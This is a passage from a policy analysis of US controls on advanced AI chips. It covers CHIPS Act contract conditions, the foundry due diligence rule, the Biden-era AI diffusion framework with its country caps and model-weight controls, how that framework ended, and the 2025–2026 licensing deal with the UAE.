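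Most of the relevant contracts already exist, and changing one normally takes the company's consent, but Commerce can ask for production data in return when a company wants a change of its own. Commerce amended the awards of 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026, and many of the changes were ones a company would want, such as later deadlines or more freedom in spending training money. In October 2026 it let GlobalFoundries redirect up to $955 million to different production. However, some of the amendments also removed requirements to provide childcare for employees, so a later administration could just as easily drop a reporting clause.

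Forcing a change would be much riskier. Commerce has treated its research partners harshly. Besides voiding Natcast's award, it ended a $285 million award for a manufacturing institute "for convenience" and withheld payment from a packaging company that kept completing milestones until it stopped work in February 2026. But as of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no factory award that Commerce had publicly rescinded. If Commerce withheld money a chipmaker had already earned, it could expect a lawsuit, and other companies would trust its contracts less.

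**Customer checks** would require a foundry to find out who owns each chip designer that places an order, and what the chips are for. Export rules already require some of this. A CHIPS contract could extend the checks to orders from American companies, since one might be a front for a foreign buyer. Commerce could put the requirement in a new award, but would again need the company's agreement to add it to a signed one.

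The checks would bind only foundries that take CHIPS Act money, and would cover only their direct customers. TSMC knows when Nvidia orders a chip but may not know which data center will buy it. A customer check could therefore expose a shell company that orders chips of its own design, but would not catch a smuggler who buys finished Nvidia servers from a dealer.

**Research on secure chips** has the clearest basis in current law. The act lists "metrology for security and supply chain verification" (metrology is the science of measurement) among the research center's subjects. In July 2026, the Department of Commerce signed a letter of intent to give OBSIDIA Semiconductors up to $34 million, about 4 percent of an $874 million package, for ways to detect counterfeit or malicious components and trace where parts came from. The same budget could pay for chips that resist tampering, or for location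 verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Commerce has research money left, so it would not need to reopen any old contract.

Even if CHIPS-funded research succeeds, Nvidia and AMD don't have to use the results in their chips, because a grant binds only the laboratory that receives it. Congress may soon make part of that decision for them. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The defense bill still has to pass. The act would bind Nvidia without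 paying it anything, and CHIPS-funded research could help make the tracking harder to defeat.

The government could put any of these conditions in a loan contract as easily as in a grant contract, and it would keep some leverage over the borrower until the loan is repaid. Shares are the weakest instrument unless the government also negotiates rights to information.

Commerce cannot add conditions to the tax credit. Any company that meets the legal requirements is entitled to it. The Treasury can ask for information to prevent fraud, as PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code* notes, but it can't require a customer check unless Congress writes one into the law. The pending extension is the obvious opportunity for Congress to do that, because companies planning to start building factories in 2027 or later have no right to the credit yet. Projects that began before the deadline are harder,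 since Congress would be changing the terms after the companies had committed their money.

The extension could also bring in chip designers, which the act now leaves out. Nvidia and AMD can't claim the credit because it covers factory costs and they own no chip factories. SEMI, a trade group for the chip industry, has asked Congress to extend the credit to chip design, 박 reports. If Congress agreed, it could require designers to report who buys their chips in order to get the credit. The cloud companies that run most of those chips would remain outside the act unless they claimed the credit for their own designs, as Google might.

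## Controls on who can have advanced chips made

A condition in a CHIPS Act contract binds only the foundry that signs it, whereas export controls also apply to foundries abroad that use American tools, including TSMC's plants in Taiwan. The controls restrict who can buy the machines and memory needed to make AI chips, and since January 2025 they have required foundries to check who designed the advanced chips they make.

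### Why production is the easiest place to count chips

A finished AI chip may pass through a server maker, a dealer and several warehouses in different countries before it reaches a data center. But very few companies own the factories, called foundries, where these chips are made. A foundry knows how many wafers (the silicon discs on which it prints chips) it has processed for each customer. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 dies the size of the H100's, so the number of wafers limits the number of chips, and test results show how many of them work.

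The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, makes foundries do the reporting because they are well placed to check the much larger number of designers and packaging companies they work with.

### Machines and memory

Foundries and memory makers depend on specialized machines, many of them from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. BIS has restricted sales of some chipmaking machines to China since 2022. In October 2023 it added equipment for making certain chips below a 16-nanometer threshold, apparently to match new Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. (The number of nanometers identifies a generation of manufacturing technology, or "node". Smaller numbers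 are newer, and TSMC makes the H100 on a 4-nanometer node.)

According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the December 2024 rule on foreign machines with American chips inside requires a license to sell a narrow group of them to any buyer in China. Almost all other controlled chipmaking equipment needs a license only if the buyer is on a special part of the Entity List, for companies that BIS links to advanced chip production. BIS put 16 companies there. A month later, it extended this second requirement to any plant that makes advanced chips, listed or not, if the seller knows the machine is going there.

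Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC also run plants in China, and SK Hynix made about 35 percent of its DRAM, the working memory in computers, there. For several years the three companies could send American equipment to these plants without individual licenses. In 2025 the Commerce Department said it would end that exemption the following year. *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025) reported that the department intended to license equipment that kept the plants running, but not equipment that would expand or upgrade them. The US government keeps some leverage over a plant long after the machines arrive, because chipmaking machines need constant maintenance and adjustment.

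The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) also added high-bandwidth memory to the control list. Until then, BIS had concentrated on processors, which are of little use for AI without fast memory. The rule covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. BIS said that every stack then in production exceeded this threshold, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

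BIS then had to correct its definition of an advanced DRAM plant. The definition was based on an industry roadmap that described theoretical memory chips, and it did not cover some real chips of the same generation. In January 2025, BIS lowered the density threshold from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter. It also expanded the definition to cover any memory die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that let manufacturers stack dies into high-bandwidth memory.

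### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

Since 2020, US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a license. Huawei still obtained "millions" of logic dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC in 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). The committee says the order went through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that it calls a Huawei front company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. The committee gives no exact number and does not explain how it arrived at "millions", so the figure is only a rough indication of scale.

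A foundry in TSMC's position had few good ways to catch such an order. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could order dies just under the threshold and have another company package them into something more powerful. Contracts could also prohibit a foundry from examining a customer's design files, and even with the files, a foundry would have difficulty telling how fast a chip will be. Foundries depended heavily on what their customers told them.

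BIS also targeted existing Ascend chips. In May 2025 it warned companies that using them anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, because the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology without the necessary license. The EAR prohibit anyone from knowingly buying, using or servicing an item involved in a violation, so a chip obtained through a front company remains a legal risk for later owners. The warning was one of three guidance documents that BIS issued as it abandoned the diffusion framework. Kharon, a risk-intelligence company, took them as a sign that the Trump administration was concentrating on China's access. A data center in Malaysia with American customers has much more reason to heed the warning than a Chinese company with no business abroad.

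### The foundry due diligence rule

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that certain logic chips are controlled AI chips for data centers, and can no longer rely on the customer's word about their performance. The presumption covers any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Unless the foundry can overcome the presumption, both it and any company that packages the chip must follow all the rules for AI chips when exporting the product.

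The original rule gave it three ways to do so:

1. The chip's designer has "approved" or "authorized" status.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list makes the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Nobody has to count transistors one by one. The foundry multiplies the density its process can achieve by the area of the die:

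transistor count = transistors per square millimeter × die area

It then adds up the transistor counts of all the dies in the package. Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter. A die of 250 square millimeters counts as 25 billion transistors and passes, but two of them in one package count as 50 billion and fail. Splitting a powerful chip into smaller dies therefore doesn't evade the limit.

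BIS chose these measures because the companies involved can verify them. A foundry always knows which node it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the company that packages the chip. A chip's performance matters more to its buyer, but the foundry would have to learn it from a customer with a motive to lie.

The approved list began with 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Amazon, Boeing and the payments company Block. To join, a designer applies to BIS, and an interagency committee reviews its owners, export record and ability to prevent misuse of its chips. Companies headquartered in restricted countries cannot join, because BIS expects they could face heavy pressure to give foundries false information. A separate list of 24 approved packaging companies included TSMC, Samsung and Amkor.

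Authorized status was a temporary alternative for designers from Taiwan and countries in the EAR's Country Groups A:1 and A:5, mostly allies that belong to international export control agreements. These designers did not have to wait for approval, but their foundries had to file quarterly reports on them. The foundry also had to complete a know-your-customer form, with questions about whether the designer was a genuine business, whether it appeared on government watch lists and whether anyone seemed to be paying too much. If a warning sign remained unresolved, the foundry had to investigate further before it could ship.

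Starting April 13, 2026, designers would have had to apply for approval to remain authorized, and they could keep the status for only 180 days after applying. Less than a week before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the deadline to December 31. BIS explained in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) that designers needed more time to apply and it needed more time to process applications. It expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers. A designer that applies on the last day could remain authorized until late June 2027.

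### Was the rule still in force?

The foundry rule had a legal weakness. Older rules already required licenses for AI chips going to China, so the presumption was enough to trigger a license requirement if the designer was there. For a designer in a country those rules did not cover, the requirement came from the diffusion framework, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that framework. Pillsbury, a law firm, says companies have to make "risk-based decisions" about complying with it.

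Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a senator from each party asked the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In a letter to BIS made public that August, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, warned of a related gap: some companies might conclude that a foundry could send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China without the required checks. He acknowledged that many in the industry already followed the stricter reading of the rules. He wanted BIS either to publish guidance confirming that reading or to formally repeal the diffusion framework and write a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries.

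BIS chose the second option in November, as part of its remote access rule. According to the National Law Review, a foundry now needs a license to deliver an AI chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. The license requirement therefore remains in place despite the repeal of the diffusion framework.

BIS also made the presumption much harder to overcome. A foundry or packaging company can no longer clear a small chip by attesting to its transistor count if the designer is from China or one of many other countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The designer generally has to be approved or authorized, and Chinese companies aren't eligible for either status. The restriction also applies if only the designer's ultimate parent is in one of the affected countries, so a foundry has to check ownership as well as addresses.

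TSMC responded within days by telling Chinese customers that it would halt some orders at 16 nanometers and below unless they obtained US licenses, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Most Chinese designers would have to use 28- or 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, which relays a Nikkei Asia report, says TSMC also held some shipments to designers outside China while it reviewed their compliance. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) says TSMC had not confirmed those delays.

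Manufacturers have used the 16/14-nanometer node for about ten years, including to make chips for phones, televisions and cars. The transistor test let foundries distinguish these chips from AI chips, and BIS has now removed it for the designers it trusts least. This makes evasion harder, but it also subjects some ordinary phone processors to a licensing system meant for data center chips.

Designers in friendly countries outside the listed groups have a different problem. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel, whose companies cannot qualify as authorized. Israeli designers of advanced AI chips that had not already been approved faced immediate disruption when the rule took effect on November 19. Their foundries need a license to deliver the chips, even to a customer in an allied country. BIS could fix this by speeding up approvals or by adding Israel to the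 places whose designers can be authorized. Otherwise, the rule gives some friendly companies a reason to look for foundries that US controls don't cover.

### What allies can do under their own laws

The US government needs allied governments to inspect factories abroad. Those governments can also use lists of goods that need an export license to stop shipments at their own borders.

In 2023, the Netherlands began requiring export licenses for some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, using a clause in EU law that lets member countries add goods for public security. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export control list that year. South Korea could use its own list to control high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung. Taiwan added Huawei to its list of foreign companies that need special scrutiny in 2025.

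These governments have less power over unlisted goods, because their rules for these mainly concern weapons and military uses and would be hard to apply to a commercial AI data center in Shanghai. CSIS found that allies also have no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Dutch officials can therefore stop a machine from leaving the Netherlands, but they have much less say over a Dutch company's product that another firm builds abroad.

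The proposed MATCH Act would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. BIS exempted countries it considered to have equivalent controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, from its December 2024 rule on foreign machines, so Washington can already apply pressure by threatening to withdraw the exemption. Using that threat too often would encourage foreign toolmakers to remove American parts. An ally that willingly enforces its own controls is more useful, because it can prosecute people American officials cannot reach.

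### The missing count of chips and buyers

The quarterly reports under the foundry rule already list the designer, the product and the quantity sold, which is much of the information a compute-management regime needs. But foundries file these reports only for authorized designers, and the reports on a designer stop once BIS approves it. The largest American AI chip designers have been on the approved list from the start, so the reports leave out the companies whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute.

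BIS has reserved the right to require reports on approved designers that raise security concerns. A regime could make those reports routine for every designer and add each chip's total processing performance. It would also need designers to name the first buyer. Auditors could then compare the foundry's reports with the designer's. If a foundry delivered 100,000 working dies and the designer could account for only 90,000 in sales and inventory, auditors would know to look for the other 10,000.

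Even this count would miss chips that China makes in its own plants. It would also miss chips that a foundry makes in Arizona and delivers inside the United States, unless a new law or a CHIPS Act contract required a report.

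## The diffusion framework: licensing chip exports country by country

Counting chips at the foundry does not control where they go next. In 2024, Biden administration officials from several departments and the intelligence agencies spent the year on a system that would require a license for every export of an advanced AI chip, with an exception for close allies and a numerical cap for most other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule took legal effect that day, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS rescinded it in November 2026.

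BIS therefore never enforced the caps. But the framework specified how much AI compute almost every country could buy, so its limits are easy to check on paper.

### A license for every destination

Before the framework, an exporter needed a license to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a restricted country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Exports to other buyers needed no license. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had obtained chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries when it extended the license requirement to every destination. The requirement covered only chips in the strictest performance tier, such as the H100. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Brazil needed a license, just as one shipped from California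 did.

BIS didn't plan to review all of these sales one by one. It sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers call tiers.

The top tier was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company there could buy chips without a license if it and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in the top tier. It had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced closed models. The seller did not have to send BIS the certificate until the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

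For the restricted countries nothing changed, and BIS would still presume denial.

Every other country was in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Each could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval until a country's licenses added up to that total, and would then deny further applications. A government that promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests could get its cap raised by up to 100 percent.

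Chips also pass through middle-tier countries on their way elsewhere. Server factories in Mexico or Malaysia could have used up their country's cap even if they exported every chip, so BIS wrote an exception for private companies that develop, make or store chips. These companies had to keep records of how many chips entered and left each site.

### What the limits come to in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap works out as follows:

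790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

If each chip runs at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, as in the earlier training-run examples, 49,900 chips perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day and reach 10^26 FLOP in 59 days. The table shows the same calculation for the framework's other main limits.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order allowance, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
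| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 73 days |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 59 days |
| Country cap, doubled | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 29 days |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 | 9 days |

Because BIS counted processing power rather than chips, a country that bought newer, more powerful models would have received fewer chips. At the National Law Review's TPP figure for Nvidia's B300, the cap comes to about 14,600 chips.

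BIS expected the cap to let middle-tier countries build "any AI models short of the frontier". The cap was loose at first and would have become strict only if the frontier moved as fast as BIS expected. In January 2025 BIS described models trained with 10^26 FLOP as the next generation, and a country that put its whole cap into one cluster could have trained such a model in two months. BIS expected much larger clusters by 2027, when the cap would have been only about 16 percent of the cluster size that BIS considered one generation behind the frontier.

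### Companies with advance approval

The framework split the existing validated end user program for trusted data centers in two. A validated end user could receive chips without a license for each shipment, and those chips did not count toward any country's cap.

Universal status was for companies headquartered in top-tier countries. One approval let a company build data centers anywhere outside the restricted countries, as long as it gave BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data center. The company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

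These percentages favored the largest companies. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in India, more than India's entire cap. A European provider with 20,000 could have put only 1,400 there.

National status was open to companies headquartered anywhere outside the restricted countries, but each approval covered only one country. BIS gave each approved company an allotment that rose every quarter until 2027. The agency aimed to keep each allotment about 12 months behind the largest training clusters it expected at the time. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with its own allotment.

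In return, both kinds of company accepted strict conditions, set out in full in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the regulation. Their data centers had to meet standards based on FedRAMP High, the US government's security requirements for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The companies also had to end any dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, avoid ties to restricted countries' militaries, report their chip inventories twice a year, and let BIS inspect their records on site.

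A company that wanted national status also had to give BIS a list of its customers and show that it could verify its chips were still in the country. The regulation suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since the delay grows if someone moves a chip far away.

Validated companies of either kind needed BIS's permission to train a closed model covered by the framework's weights control in a country outside the top tier. A national validated end user in India could therefore have owned 319,900 H100s in 2027, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in nine days, without being allowed to do it. The duties on validated companies came closer to a full compute-management regime than anything else in the framework, because they covered the chips, the customers and the use.

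### One company's choices

Suppose a Polish-owned data center company in Warsaw wanted 1,500 H100s to serve banks and startups. It could have used the small-order exception, which allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. The exception excluded distributors, so the company would have had to buy directly from an exporter. It would also have had to certify that its order stayed within the yearly limit. For a shipment above roughly 200 H100s, the seller would have had to notify BIS in advance. The order would not have counted toward Poland's cap.

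If the company wanted 10,000 more, it would have needed a license. The application had to include a purchase order, though the purchase could be conditional on approval. BIS would have presumed approval and counted the order as 158 million TPP, a fifth of Poland's total. But if other Polish buyers had already bought the equivalent of 45,000 H100s, only about 4,900 would have been left. Companies therefore had a reason to order chips even before they needed them.

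To grow past the cap, the company could have applied for national validated end user status, which would have allowed it nearly 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025. It would have had to replace any Huawei networking equipment, hand its customer list to a foreign government and possibly rebuild its server halls. It might also have had to wait for the United States and the host government to reach an arrangement. One passage of the regulation made this a condition of approval, while another provided only that the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government first.

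The company could instead have rented chips from an American cloud provider with universal status. The framework put no new restrictions on renting chips to run trained models, or on using a model over the internet. But a company that sells computing power would then have been reselling a competitor's product.

A German company might have found it easier than a Polish one to get chips for a data center in Poland. BIS explained that the cap applied to buyers headquartered outside the top tier of countries. The German company would still have needed a license, but BIS would have presumed approval, apparently without counting the chips against Poland's cap. A Polish company could not have gotten the same treatment by registering a subsidiary in Berlin, because the rule considered where the ultimate parent was headquartered.

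### The control on closed model weights

To guard against model theft, the framework included what Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) calls the first export controls on model weights. They covered closed models (those whose weights are kept private) trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Exporting these weights anywhere required a license, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the top tier.

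Companies from the top tier could receive the weights without a license and store them in most of the world if the building met the security standards. Under those standards, if an interface was fast enough for a thief to extract the weights within six months, the company had to replace it with one that allowed only specific tasks, such as answering questions. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second.

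The control also applied to foreign developers. If a French company trained a model on chips subject to the EAR, the weights fell under the EAR too. Because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American technology, few developers outside China could have avoided the control.

BIS did not control models whose developers publish the weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. Developers could also retrain an open model to a limited extent without bringing it under the control. BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because people would have no reason to steal it when they could download a better model.

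That second exemption is sensible, but it gave foreign companies some control over the threshold. If DeepSeek published the weights of a better model, American developers could export the weights of every closed model less capable than it. A developer could also escape the control by publishing a model's weights. BIS had justified the control partly by the danger that a terrorist organization would obtain an advanced model's weights and keep them forever. Publishing the weights creates the same danger, but in the rule BIS promised only to keep monitoring it.

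### Were worldwide limits necessary?

American companies disagreed about the framework. Mondaq reports that several prominent technology firms publicly criticized it, while other AI companies supported it. Anthropic favored strict chip controls, while Nvidia and AMD, which would have lost sales, opposed the framework.

The argument for covering every country is that smugglers and front companies can choose where they buy. If BIS requires licenses for Malaysia, they can buy in a country where it doesn't. A worldwide requirement leaves no such country. It also provides the visibility that Sastry, Heim and colleagues wanted, because each license application names a buyer, a location and a quantity.

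The small-order exception partly answered ITIF's objection to the burden, since it would have spared many ordinary businesses a license application. BIS has since tried a narrower approach, adding only five countries to the list in November 2026. This burdens exporters much less, but it works only if BIS notices quickly when the trade moves to another country.

The caps are harder to defend than the license requirement. Every middle-tier country got the same cap, and *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, predicted that giving India and the Solomon Islands the same allocation would be a "compliance nightmare". The cap allowed India about 35 H100s per million people and the Solomon Islands a cluster that would draw more than 60 megawatts, although nobody there was asking for one. An unused cap in a small country would also have let a front company order many chips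 that it meant to send elsewhere.

The caps were generous in total. About 120 countries at 49,900 H100s each comes to 6 million, or 40 percent of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in early 2026. Only a few countries with big plans for data centers would have reached their limit. A supporter could reply that BIS was worried about exactly those countries, and that they could have doubled their cap or used the validated end user program. But if the caps mattered only in those countries, BIS could have negotiated with their governments and left the rest alone.

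The European Union objected that the framework split its members between tiers. BIS gave two criteria for the top tier: a government had to have measures against diversion, and its economy had to encourage companies to use AI in ways that served common security interests. Its explanation listed the 18 allies without comparing them with the countries left out. Under the split, a German buyer that wanted to use the license exception would have had to promise not to resell its chips to a Polish company, although both belong to the EU's single market. The European Commission argued that all EU members should be able to buy without limits, and its spokesman called them "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk", according to ABC News. BIS had a point that chips can leak from any member country once they are inside a market without internal borders, but that is a reason to treat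 the EU as one unit, which the framework did not do.

Huawei had few chips to export, so the warning that capped countries would buy from China instead applied more to the 2030s than to the framework's three years. The published limits were at least predictable, so governments could plan around them more easily than around individual decisions in Washington.

### Could buyers evade the caps with many small orders?

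The small-order exception was the framework's weakest part. A cluster of 1,700 H100s would need 4.7 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and the model would be badly out of date by then, so one such order posed no risk for frontier training. But the allowance applied to each customer and renewed every January, so orders could add up.

A single company that took its full allowance at the start of each year would have had 5,100 H100s by the third year and reached 10^26 FLOP in about 2.6 years instead of 4.7. Ten companies doing the same from 2025 to 2027 would together have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than their country's whole cap, and none of it would have counted toward the cap.

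BIS had anticipated some of this. It counted orders by ultimate parent, so a company couldn't multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. Buyers also couldn't use the exception to transfer chips to one another within a country. The seller had to send BIS the buyer's signed certificate within 30 days of each shipment, which would have given BIS a list of buyers.

None of these rules would have stopped ten front companies with ten different owners on paper. BIS could have spotted them by comparing addresses, directors and bank accounts, but the certificates arrived by email after the chips had left, and the rule did not require officials to check them against each other. A smuggler would still have had to gather the chips in one place, which is harder to hide than a false owner. Requiring customers to register before their first order would have let BIS look for common owners in advance,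 with a modest burden on honest buyers. Lowering the allowance would also have helped, but more universities and ordinary businesses would have had to apply for licenses.

The rules for counting chips had a similar weakness. According to BIS, chips that an owner lost, broke, moved or resold stopped counting against a country's cap. This was fair to companies whose chips wore out, but a dishonest company could have sold chips to a smuggler, reported them lost and ordered replacements. The framework required validated end users, but not ordinary license holders, to report thefts and losses to BIS.

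### How the framework ended

On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the framework, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". In the web version of the release, Commerce said it had announced a rescission, and in the PDF it said it had "initiated" one, but the framework stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and a replacement rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

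A year later, the discrepancy between the press release and the regulations still on the books became an issue for Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses and to the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to strike the rule down. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release counted as a rule.

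Commerce argued that it did not, because the press release only marked the start of a longer process and told the public how the department would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated May 12, agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, since Commerce had taken none of the formal steps to carry it out. But GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce the framework was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The non-enforcement decision applied to every company the framework covered, governed future conduct and changed the department's policy, and Commerce had not issued it as a draft or asked for comments.

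Pillsbury reported that BIS had not done so and had not indicated whether it would. GAO's opinion did not restore the caps. Lawmakers could have voted to overturn the non-enforcement policy only if Commerce's decision came before Congress, and the president could have vetoed the result. Still, GAO's reasoning applies to any future administration that wants to stop enforcing an export control by press release, including one that inherits a strengthened compute-management regime and supports it less than its predecessor did.

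BIS first tried to formally rescind the framework in February 2026, when it sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory review office. The office announced in March that BIS had withdrawn the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the draft as a new licensing system based on the size of the buyer's cluster. BIS eventually rescinded the framework in the remote access rule, released on November 16, after it had been in the regulations for 22 months. BIS says in the rule that the framework "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA reports.

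### Would it have worked?

The framework can only be judged on its design, because it has no outcomes to evaluate. Its record-keeping was the best part. BIS would have learned who was buying large numbers of chips in more than a hundred countries, and would have received inventories twice a year from the biggest data center companies. But the framework required little of ordinary buyers in allied countries, and it covered chips inside the United States only if their owner wanted validated status abroad.

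By 2027, the caps would probably have been adequate to prevent frontier training in the middle tier by anyone who followed the rules. But people willing to break the rules could have used the small-order exception to get about as many chips as the caps allowed. The validated end user program looks stronger because it combined a limit on chips with inspections and a rule about training. No one can know how many companies would have accepted those terms.

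Both sides also made predictions that nobody has been able to test. BIS based the national allotments on a forecast that the largest clusters would grow roughly eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. It said the forecast came from an extensive analysis, but it published the figures without the calculation. If clusters had grown more slowly, approved companies in the middle tier would have caught up with the frontier, and BIS would have had to freeze their allotments in its annual review. Opponents predicted that caps would drive customers to Chinese suppliers, but testing that would have taken several years of caps.

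Sales after May 2025 can show only whether a country bought more than its cap would have allowed. If a middle-tier country took in 100,000 H100 equivalents, the cap would have limited its purchases. Even this is hard to establish, because customs records give the value of servers but not their TPP, and some servers are soon shipped on to another country. BIS did not require licenses for most of the middle tier during these months, so it had no applications from which to total sales.

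Sales data cannot show what the framework would have changed. A country that went over 49,900 H100s might have doubled its cap, or its largest data center company might have won national status. Chinese buyers who lost one route might have found another. The months before May 2025 are also an unreliable baseline, because companies knew a deadline was coming and had good reason to ship early. The Trump administration then made its own deals and rules for many of the same countries, so a change in their purchases after May 2025 may have nothing to do with the lack of caps.

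## Licenses by negotiation: the deals and rules of 2025 and 2026

When the Trump administration dropped the diffusion framework in May 2025, it set no new limit on how many AI chips a country could buy. It preferred to decide case by case who could have them and to ask for something in return, such as security measures, investment in the United States or money. It bargained this way with the United Arab Emirates, a military partner, and with China, the main target of the chip controls. The law firm review *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (Miller & Chevalier, 2026) notes that the government increasingly used export controls in this period as a foreign policy tool, rather than mainly for national security.

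### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

The United States and the Emirates signed a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025. BIS approved AI chips for the Emirati government and certain companies, and the Emirates promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. The Emirates also promised to prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology.

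In July 2026 BIS wrote this special treatment into the EAR. It moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, which is mostly for close allies, but most Emirati buyers still need a license for AI chips. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the exceptions. Government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned corporations, can receive chips without a license. So can eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only Emirati companies exempted are G42, an AI company, and Core42.

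According to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*, the approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" or ask BIS for an advisory opinion, for which BIS would consider their compliance record and American security interests. Any other Emirati company must also ask for an opinion. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls this process "undefined", so applicants can't tell what BIS will require.

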